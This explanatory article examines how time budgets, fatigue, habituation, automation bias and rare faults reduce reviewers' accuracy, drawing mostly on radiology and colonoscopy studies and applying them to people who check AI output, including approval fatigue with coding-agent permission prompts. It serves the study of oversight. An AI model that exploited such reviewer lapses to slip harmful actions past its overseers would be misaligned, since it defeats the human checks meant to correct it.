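# How reviewer time budgets and fatigue limit human oversight of AI output

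## What is a reviewer's time budget, and how is a reviewer's accuracy measured?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which particular people have the job of monitoring a system and the power to correct an output, halt a process or pass a case to someone more senior. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Much of the work consists of looking at items one after another and deciding whether each is acceptable. The person who does this is a reviewer, and an item may be a medical scan, a chatbot's answer, a change to a program's code, or an action that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) proposes to take.

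A reviewer's time budget is the time available for each item. A cell screener who examines 100 slides, the daily maximum under US law, has 4.8 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. That assumes no breaks, meetings or training, and no time lost between slides. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, a survey of radiologists, reports that other duties and task-switching can take up to 50% of working time. At that rate, the screener would have 2.4 minutes per slide. The time budget is therefore net review hours divided by the number of items, where net review hours are paid hours minus all time not spent reviewing.

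Some real budgets are tighter. People who graded answers from Bard, Google's early chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. At that pace, a grader would review 160 answers in an eight-hour day.

A reviewer's time budget also depends on what counts as one item. McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, counted every CT and MRI examination at one institution from 1999 to 2010 and divided the images among the radiologists on duty. The load rose from 2.9 images a minute to 16.1, or one image every three to four seconds. But the same totals imply that the average examination grew from about 110 images to about 640, so the time per examination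 was just under 40 minutes in both years. The time budget therefore fell by more than 80% per image but hardly changed per examination. *Radiologist burnout* avoids this problem by defining workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. Code review has the same problem, since a "change" can be ten lines or two thousand.

### Counting right and wrong judgments

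Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are faulty. The prevalence, the share of items that are faulty, is then 0.1%. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers, one who reads every item and one who passes every item unread.

| | Reads every item | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged (of 10) | 8 | 0 |
| Faulty items missed | 2 | 10 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged (of 9,990) | 500 | 0 |
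| Sound items correctly passed | 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Share of all judgments that are correct | 94.98% | 99.9% |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of sound items that the reviewer passes. When faults are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how often a reviewer approves items, so it is nearly worthless as a measure of oversight. For example, if 0.1% of items are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without opening it is right 99.9% of the time, while a reviewer who checks the items may be right only about 95% of the time.

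The diligent reviewer has drawbacks too. Someone must now look at 508 flagged items to find 8 real faults, or about one in 64. At 100 items a day, this reviewer sees a faulty item about once in ten working days, and this rarity makes people more likely to miss it.

The rarity of faulty items also makes sensitivity hard to measure. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so a hundred days of work would barely separate a good reviewer from a poor one. Researchers can enrich a test set with extra faulty items or run a very large study. In *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of research on tired radiologists, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) favour the large study because there is reasonable evidence that radiologists' behaviour on enriched test sets does not carry over to the clinic.

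### Telling faults apart, and being willing to flag them

Suppose the diligent reviewer goes from catching 8 in 10 faults to catching 6. The reviewer may have become worse at spotting faults, or may spot them as well as before but be more reluctant to flag them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the limits of the senses, distinguishes between these two explanations.

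The theory treats each item as giving the reviewer some impression of how suspect it is. Faulty items look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faults look innocent and some sound items look odd. The reviewer flags whatever falls above a certain line, the decision threshold. Raising the line reduces both correct flags and false alarms, and lowering it increases both, as *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains for family doctors who must decide which patients to refer for suspected cancer. In the usual version of the model both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and two numbers describe the reviewer:

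$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

H is the share of faulty items flagged, and F is the share of sound items flagged. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The distance between the two groups, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. The position of the threshold is c, and a higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging an item. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4.

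*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* points out that psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", while in medicine the word means the share of faults caught. "Discrimination" is therefore a safer name for d′.

If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of false alarms helps show whether the reviewer's threshold has risen or their discrimination has worsened. If only the threshold has changed, the model predicts that false alarms drop from 500 to about 130. If only discrimination has changed, it predicts that they rise to about 1,450. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise decades of attention research because many experiments recorded only the catch rate, or used tasks with so few false alarms that a further fall could not be detected. Tiredness and haste could affect either discrimination or the threshold. A hurried reviewer has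 gathered less evidence, which lowers discrimination, but may also start passing doubtful items because a flag takes longer to write up than an approval.

Where the threshold ought to sit depends on prevalence and on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule. The reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is more than β\* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

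$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The V terms are the values of a correct pass (CR) and a catch (H), and the C terms are the costs of a false alarm (FA) and a miss (M). With 10 faults in 10,000 items, the first fraction is 999. If the stakes were equal for sound and faulty items, the reviewer should flag an item only on overwhelming evidence and would miss most faults. The reviewer in the table flags at a ratio of about 2.7, which makes sense only if the stakes in a faulty item are about 370 times those in a sound one. That multiple is far too high for a typing error but may be too low for a command that wipes a company's database. Few organisations have probably worked out such a figure, so in practice reviewers settle on their own threshold.

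That threshold can shift without a significant change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the shift. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. They took 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. The participants were lay people who each did 20 word puzzles, so the size of the shift means little for professional review.

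In real work, reviewers differ in skill as well as in threshold. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied 4.67 million chest X-rays from US veterans' emergency rooms and found that the radiologists who diagnosed the most pneumonia also missed the most cases, according to *Missed diagnoses*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. If the radiologists had differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would have missed fewer cases. Differences in skill accounted for 78% of the variation in misses. Gentzkow attributes the pattern to less skilled radiologists diagnosing many patients because they aren't sure. Telling them to be more cautious would add false alarms without improving their skill.

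### Fatigue, vigilance decrement, habituation and automation bias

People often call any reviewer who has stopped catching errors "tired." The word covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Fatigue in the strict sense is reduced capacity after long work or lost sleep. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an experiment in which 12 radiologists read bone X-rays once during a normal day and once after an overnight shift. The radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after the shift. Researchers measure fatigue with questionnaires, reaction tests and changes in how the eyes focus, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little work linking any of these measures to missed findings.

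A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as time on a monitoring task increases, and it can affect even well-rested people. Researchers began studying it after radar operators got worse at spotting enemy ships and aircraft the longer they watched. In one modern test, people watch a stream of pictures and respond to the one in ten that stays on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Skinner and Giesbrecht report that performance drops within three minutes. The natural remedy is a shorter session or a change of task.

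Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that a person has seen many times. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had also been working longer by then, so part of the drop may be a vigilance decrement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but a well-rested user might approve prompts just as quickly. Showing fewer prompts, or making high-stakes prompts look different, should help more than rest.

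Automation bias means accepting a machine's judgment without checking it enough, and it can happen even when a reviewer isn't tired. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite experienced developers who took a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its automated tests. Among other remedies, they propose having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. This would not help with fatigue, such as that of a radiologist at the end of a night shift.

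### Why so much of the evidence comes from medicine

Radiologists make many similar judgments, and hospitals keep the images. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observes that virtually everything a radiologist does can be reviewed years later, which is rare elsewhere in medicine. Hospital systems also record when each reading took place. Most importantly, later events can reveal misses. For example, Chan and colleagues counted a pneumonia as missed if the patient returned within ten days of a negative reading and then had the disease. England's breast screening programme has a single records system that exchanges data with the national cancer registry, so researchers can trace a later cancer back to the mammogram that a reader had passed as normal.

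A published sensitivity depends partly on who decided what counted as a fault and how much they knew. Brady cites an error rate of 3–5% of all imaging studies in everyday practice, and an average of 30% when researchers go back over old ones. Hindsight accounts for some of the higher rate. In one study of women with newly diagnosed breast cancer, reviewers found signs of the disease on 41% of earlier mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew about the later diagnosis. Three experienced radiologists who reread abdominal scans had major disagreements with their own earlier reports 32% of the time.

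Reviewers' mistakes are harder to detect in AI review than in medicine, because later events, such as a patient's return to the hospital, seldom reveal that a chatbot's answer was bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that signal detection still suits AI review, and they extend it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. But someone must choose a standard of fairness before unfair outputs can be counted.

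People who review AI output have quite different time budgets depending on the setting. Contractors grade samples of chatbot answers, as they did for Bard. Engineers check finished code changes. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and return changes for review by morning, Anthropic reports. Automated systems at OpenAI flag conversations that may involve plans for violence or other violations, and trained staff then assess them in context, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If the filter works at all, violations are far more common in the flagged conversations than in the full traffic, and the reviewers never see the conversations it doesn't flag. Permission prompts reach users in the middle of their own work, with no time set aside for review, so each second of checking delays their task. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most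 of these prompts by default with an automated check for Claude Code users on its individual and team plans.

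## How much time does one item need, and what happens when the time is cut?

Whether a time budget is too tight depends on how long the work takes. Radiology has good measurements of this because radiologists' dictation software logs when they start a report and when they first save it.

In *Time Is Money*, Sexauer and Bestler (2022) collected these logs for 108,310 CT scans from University Hospital Basel. The raw times are unreliable because a report left open overnight counts as a full night's work, and one saved early for a phone call counts as a couple of minutes. For head CTs, the raw median was 8.9 minutes and the raw mean 27.2. Sexauer and Bestler fitted a statistical model to separate ordinary readings from interrupted ones, and estimated an average of 16.1 minutes per head CT. To check this, two radiologists timed 329 of their own uninterrupted readings, and their head CTs took 14.9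 minutes on average. The two had only one and four years of experience, though, and took 19.8 and 15.5 minutes per scan respectively. Senior radiologists may well be faster than either.

Plain X-rays take much less time to report than CTs. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's in London, measured the time from opening a study to signing the report. His comparison cases averaged one minute for an X-ray and 25 minutes for a CT, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). The CT figure is higher than Basel's partly because Lazic's measurement started earlier and included interruptions.

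Reading time also depends on what the radiologist is looking for. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports that four radiologists working alone in the UK's lung cancer screening trial averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per chest CT. Radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs took 5.3 minutes in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*. A full chest CT report in Basel took about three times as long. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* gives two published average reading times for screening mammograms and one for tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers.

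| Examination | Average reading time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | 1.0 min | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Screening mammogram | 35 s and 76 s | *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* |
| Breast tomosynthesis | 2.8 min | *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* |
| Chest CT, search for clots | 5.3 min | *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* |
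| Chest CT, cancer screening | 7.0–12.4 min | *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* |
| Chest CT, full report | 14.4–15.8 min | Sexauer and Bestler |
| Head CT, full report | 14.9–16.1 min | Sexauer and Bestler |
| Abdominal CT, full report | 15.8–17.9 min | Sexauer and Bestler |
| CT for multiple injuries | 32.2–39.2 min | Sexauer and Bestler |

In a US malpractice case from 2020, a radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT of the head and neck and allegedly missed bleeding around the brain. The patient's lawyer used keystroke records to argue that the radiologist had been careless. The reading time was well under the Basel average for a head CT alone, but an average reflects habit and staffing as well as the time a scan needs, so it can't show whether six minutes was too few.

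### Five radiologists at double speed

In a pilot study at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested whether radiologists miss more when they hurry. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) called the study a sobering contribution. The researchers chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Five senior radiologists first established their usual reporting times. Each then reported a random set of 12 scans at normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast.

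At normal speed, the five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%). At double speed, they made them in 16 of 60 (27%), a statistically significant difference (P = .032). Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

This is good evidence that halving the time can do harm, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. Treating the 120 readings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 30 percentage points for the increase in misses. The true uncertainty is wider, because each radiologist contributed 24 of the readings. Four of the five radiologists missed more when given less time, and if the time had no effect, chance alone would produce a result of at least four out of five 19% of the time.

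The radiologists were also told to hurry, at a pace they had not chosen or practised. People who always work that fast may have found ways to cope, or may have stopped noticing what they miss. The cut in looking time may also have been larger than half. If a report takes 16 minutes, and 6 of those go on dictation that the radiologist can't speed up, halving the total leaves 2 minutes for looking instead of 10. Cutting the usual time by a tenth or a quarter might do much less damage, but the pilot didn't test that.

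### Why the slower readings can contain more errors

Radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin reject the idea that speed causes errors. They reviewed the literature and found no credible link in either direction, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*. They object, fairly, to generalising from a few radiologists reading a few scans. They add that subspecialists often read both faster and more accurately because they know the type of scan. Studies rarely account for distractions, fatigue or the length of the working day.

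From this, Muroff and Berlin conclude that speed does not influence accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a lack of good evidence for a link doesn't show that there is none, and most of their argument concerns differences between radiologists. Fast radiologists may be no worse than slow ones, but any of them might still get worse with half the time.

Lazic took missed findings raised at the hospital's discrepancy meetings over two years and matched each with an error-free scan read by the same radiologist. The matched scan covered the same body part for the same clinical reason, and the radiologist had read it at about the same time of day. CT scans with a missed finding took 25.8 minutes on average, and their matches took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant.

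However, the comparison included only 27 CT pairs, so it could have failed to detect a large effect. Reading times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the CT difference runs from about 8 minutes faster to about 10 minutes slower. Radiologists could have spent nearly a third less time than usual on the missed cases without the study detecting it.

In a larger comparison, Ivanovic and colleagues studied 564 brain and spine examinations that contained a diagnostic error and 1,019 that did not, again matching by radiologist and type of examination. Those with errors had taken 16.3 minutes to read, compared with 14.8 minutes for those without. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how many examinations the radiologist read that shift, longer readings had significantly higher odds of containing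 an error.

Longer reading times probably go with more errors because hard scans take longer and also produce more errors, so the link doesn't imply that radiologists should read faster. Matching scans by examination type doesn't remove this problem, because one brain MRI may be normal and the next may show three diseases and an old operation. *The Composite Severity Score for Lumbar Spine MRI* shows that the severity of degenerative disease in the lower back predicts how long radiologists spend on the scan. Another weakness of the brain and spine study is that it measured reading time from the completion of the previous report, so a phone call between two scans counted as reading time.

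A made-up example shows how strong this confounding can be. Suppose half of a radiologist's scans are easy and take 10 minutes each, and the radiologist misses something in 2% of them. The other half are hard and take 25 minutes each, with a miss rate of 10%. The scans with misses will have taken 22.5 minutes on average, and the others about 17. If the time for every scan is halved and this doubles both miss rates, the scans with misses still take longer than the others, at 11.3 minutes against 8.4. Someone who looked only at the hospital's logs of these times would find no sign that the faster pace had caused more misses.

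It matters whether a reviewer is slow or rushed. A slow reviewer takes longer than colleagues, perhaps from inexperience or habit, while a rushed reviewer has less time than they would otherwise take. Expert radiologists find abnormalities faster than trainees and make fewer errors, perhaps partly because they need fewer eye movements to reach a suspicious spot. Ranking reviewers by pace would reward speed that comes from skill and speed that comes from carelessness equally. A time limit rushes reviewers, and only an experiment that changes the time available can measure its effect.

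### What experts see in a fraction of a second

Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, ran such an experiment with chest X-rays. Four observers looked at 120 films: 40 with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 from healthy people. They viewed the films for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. The researchers compared the share of cancers caught at the same false alarm rate, 20%, so that a change in how readily observers flagged films would not be mistaken for a change in how well they could tell cancerous films from healthy ones.

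At a quarter of a second, the observers caught 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they caught 98% and 74%. The 30% rate is little better than chance, since someone flagging films at random would catch 20% at the same false alarm rate. The observers' d′, which measures how well they could tell films with cancer from films without, was about 1.4 for obvious cancers seen for a quarter of a second, nearly the same as for subtle ones seen without a time limit (1.5). Detection fell considerably once viewing time dropped below four seconds.

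The observers judged single flat images and did not have to write a report, so four seconds is no guide to how long reading an X-ray should take in a clinic. The experiment does show how much the effect of a time limit depends on the fault. A four-second limit might have seemed generous if tested only on obvious cancers, but the observers missed more than a quarter of the subtle ones however long they looked.

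Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, briefly showed 23 radiologists a set of mammograms, including some from women who had received a normal result and later developed breast cancer. The radiologists detected signs of abnormality at better than chance, even before anything was visible. They seem to get an overall impression of the breast tissue before they search any part of it.

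More time does little to improve this first impression. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* compared half a second with unlimited viewing and found no consistent difference in how well radiologists did, though the signal was weak in both cases. First impressions are also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice after half-second looks, and only 13 were consistent enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was also poor. A first impression may help radiologists decide where to spend time, but it is too unreliable to clear a patient on its own.

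### The six-minute rule in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has better evidence on working times because doctors have run randomised trials. The doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

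Experts had suggested that doctors take at least six minutes to withdraw the colonoscope, so that they could inspect the colon properly. *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) compared 12 experienced doctors in one practice. When they removed nothing, their average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths in 28.3% of screened patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. But each doctor chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have been more careful in general.

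A randomized trial with 1,027 patients answers that objection. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022) compared six-minute and nine-minute withdrawals, which doctors paced with a timer. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of patients at six minutes and 36.6% at nine. The rate rose most among less experienced doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%, so extra time can apparently make up for some lack of skill.

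The adenoma detection rate is a flawed score because a doctor who finds one growth out of three gets the same credit as a doctor who finds all three. In some trials, doctors therefore examine each stretch of bowel twice and count any adenoma found only on the second pass as a miss. Four expert doctors did this with 200 patients. They missed 48.0% of the adenomas when the first pass took three minutes and 22.9% when it took six, yet the detection rates were nearly identical, at 39.2% and 40.6%.

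The Hospitalist covered a Chinese trial of the same kind that compared six minutes with nine. Doctors missed 36.6% of adenomas in a six-minute first look and 14.5% in a nine-minute one. The design exaggerates this gap because patients who had the six-minute look first had a nine-minute look second, and the other group had the reverse, so doctors had more time to find what the shorter first look had missed. The detection rates don't have this problem, and they were also higher with nine minutes (42.3% versus 33.5%).

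Routine records show a rather different result. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,780 procedures from seven Israeli units. Doctors found adenomas in 9.3% of examinations that took under six minutes and in 37.6% of those that took over ten. Much of this difference arises because removing a growth takes time, so finding one makes the examination longer. To account for this, they calculated each doctor's average time from examinations in which the doctor found no polyps and took no samples, and compared it with the detection rate across all of that doctor's patients.

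| Average inspection time of the doctors in each quarter | Examinations with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| 3.6 min | 14.2% |
| 5.6 min | 20.9% |
| 6.9 min | 23.0% |
| 8.6 min | 22.1% |

In the study by Khader and colleagues, the benefit fades at about seven minutes, while the trials found clear gains between six and nine. Both results can be right, because the study compared habitually slow doctors with habitually quick ones, and some of the slow ones may need the time because they are less skilled. The trials made the same kind of doctor take longer. They are the better guide for setting a time budget, though doctors who know a timer is running may also look harder.

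In 2024, American gastroenterology societies raised their target for the average withdrawal time in a normal examination from six minutes to eight, partly because of such trials (Schoenfeld, 2024, *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*). Khader and colleagues compared 107 doctors, of whom only 20 met the new target. A doctor can also spend nine minutes on withdrawal and still look at the wrong folds. Gellad, who commented on the Chinese trial for The Hospitalist, thinks timing is useful for doctors whose detection rates fall short but should not become a goal in itself.

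### The curve of sensitivity against time

Together, these experiments suggest that accuracy rises steeply with the time spent per item at first, then levels off, often well below 100%. Eye-tracking studies help explain both the rise and the plateau.

In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 13 radiologists searched lung CTs for small nodules. They spent 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average and searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue. Of their 992 correct detections, 990 were close to a point they had looked at, so a nodule in an unsearched area was almost certain to go unreported. Radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, and more time would have let them search more.

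But the radiologists missed many nodules in the areas they searched. Those areas contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the radiologist, but the radiologists reported only between 47 and 114. *Detection or decision errors?* found the same problem with chest X-rays, where observers' eyes had landed on most of the nodules. Someone who has looked straight at a nodule and taken it for a blood vessel may make the same mistake again if given another five minutes. This is probably why the curve levels off where it does.

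A simple model of such a search is

$$S(t) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where S(t) is sensitivity after time t, S_max is the ceiling set by what the reviewer can recognise, and τ is the time it takes to get about 63% of the way there. The model assumes that the chance of coming across a fault that the reviewer hasn't yet found stays constant. Real experts look at suspicious places first, so their curves probably start more steeply.

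Even this rough version shows why cutting review time can sharply reduce detection in one experiment and have almost no effect in another. A reviewer who normally spends three times τ on an item reaches 95% of the ceiling, and halving the time lowers that to 78%. For a reviewer who normally spends only τ, the same cut lowers it from 63% to 39%. A reviewer who spends ten times τ would lose less than one percentage point. The value of τ also differs by fault. *Evaluation of polyp detection in relation to procedure time* (2004) found that doctors with longer procedures detected more growths overall, but found no clear link for polyps larger than 20 millimetres, which are presumably hard to miss at any speed.

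Least is known about how intermediate reading times affect errors, yet most staffing decisions fall in that range. For full CT reports, the experimental evidence covers only two speeds, normal and double, and five people. Ivanovic and colleagues found that longer readings were associated with more errors on weekdays but not at weekends, when radiologists read faster. They suggested, among other explanations, that errors may depend on reading time only within certain ranges, as Stempniak reported for Radiology Business. If so, a department could cut reading times for years without visible harm, then see misses rise after one more small cut.

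The benefit of adding time to an already long review is also uncertain, because the extra time may produce false alarms as well as catches. Christensen and colleagues found that trainee radiologists' observations late in a search were more often wrong than right. Colonoscopy research provides little evidence on this, because the detection rate counts only adenomas confirmed by a laboratory. It therefore leaves out unnecessary removals, which still carry risks for the patient.

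## Why do reviewers miss rare faults even when they are rested?

Even people who are rested and have no time limit miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer is more likely to miss a given fault when nearly all the other items in the queue are sound than when many are faulty.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often there was one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Two years later, the group had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Misses again rose considerably when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, according to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on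 perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021).

The haste that may come from answering "no" hundreds of times in a row seems to explain only some misses. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether any frequent answer becomes hasty by putting a target in 98% of the bags. People did not rush their "yes" answers, but they raised more false alarms, so they had apparently adjusted to what they expected to see. Slips of the hand do explain some misses in simple searches, where people who can take back their last answer catch some of their own mistakes. In videos of road hazards, though, viewers still missed more hazards when hazards were rare, even if they could correct their answers.

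The effect has held up well since. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift. Their d′ did not change reliably, and the size of the shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

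### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about a missed target, so the effect also needs to be tested in professionals at work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary screening work of a Boston hospital over nine months. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

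| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six test readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone with the same training. Tiredness can't easily explain why the clinic missed more, since the test session lasted about three hours.

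The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists believed that their readings affected patients' care only in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful there, which is reasonable, but clinics also have interruptions and queues. It is also uncertain whether the radiologists only raised their decision threshold in the clinic. If they had, under the standard signal detection model they would have flagged about 10% of the 50 normal mammograms there, but they flagged ten (20%). They may also have searched less thoroughly. But each inserted mammogram had only one reader in the clinic, and ten false alarms are too few to rule out a pure change in threshold.

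An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases overall. This seems to contradict these results, but that measure ignores where each radiologist sets the threshold. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in threshold.

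### The multiple-decision model

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect by treating the review of one item as a series of small decisions. The reviewer looks at one spot and flags the item if the spot is suspicious enough to exceed the decision threshold. Otherwise, the reviewer moves to another spot or, after searching for long enough, gives up and passes the item. The point at which the reviewer gives up is the quitting threshold.

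Rarity changes two thresholds, so reviewers demand more evidence before flagging a spot and stop searching sooner. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, the decision threshold and the time people spent before answering "no" both changed with prevalence, while sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to find a target did not. A single overall threshold would explain the extra misses but not the shorter searches.

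Suppose, as an invented example, that every item has ten spots to check and a faulty item has one bad spot. The reviewer's d′ for each spot is 4. When faults are common, the reviewer checks all ten spots and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. When faults are rare, the reviewer checks only eight spots and needs stronger evidence to flag one, so wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged |
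|---|---|---|
| Faults common | 8% | 4.9% |
| Higher decision threshold only | 18% | 1.0% |
| Earlier quitting only | 26% | 3.9% |
| Both changes | 35% | 0.8% |

Quitting earlier is a worse tradeoff than raising the decision threshold, because it adds many misses and removes few false alarms. If a researcher scored whole items, quitting earlier would also make d′ appear to fall, even though the reviewer judged each spot as well as before. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so a higher decision threshold probably causes a larger share of the added misses in real experiments than in this example.

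Researchers still dispute parts of the model. A person watching a continuously moving display never finishes one item and moves to the next, so there is no obvious moment to quit. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that in such displays rarity instead raises the threshold an object must reach before the searcher attends to it. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues extend the original model to cover time on task as well as rarity.

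*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. In the study, 60 people each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. As usual, people missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. But once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to the prediction of who would miss a target.

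Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering is the whole explanation, and their timing data support that caution. People took slightly longer over empty displays when their minds wandered, whereas rarity made them faster, so mind wandering doesn't explain why people stop searching early. The evidence is also limited because the task was extremely dull and participants reported their own lapses. Still, the result matters for choosing a remedy, because a reviewer who is thinking about something else needs a way to stay engaged, and telling them to flag more doubtful cases may do little good.

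### Why correct feedback can make reviewers stricter

Telling reviewers after each item whether they were right may make them miss more rare faults. Lyu and colleagues showed 51 people a series of dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the share drawn from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People then became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue when they got feedback after each dot, while the same people became more willing when they got none. Their ability to tell blue dots from purple ones, measured by d′, stayed about the same in both cases.

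Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can only watch their own answers, while people with feedback can watch their errors. Someone who notices a long run of "no" answers may start to say "yes" more often to compensate. But when blue dots are rare, most of the errors that feedback reveals are false alarms, and the natural response is to flag less. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback round first stayed strict in the round without it.

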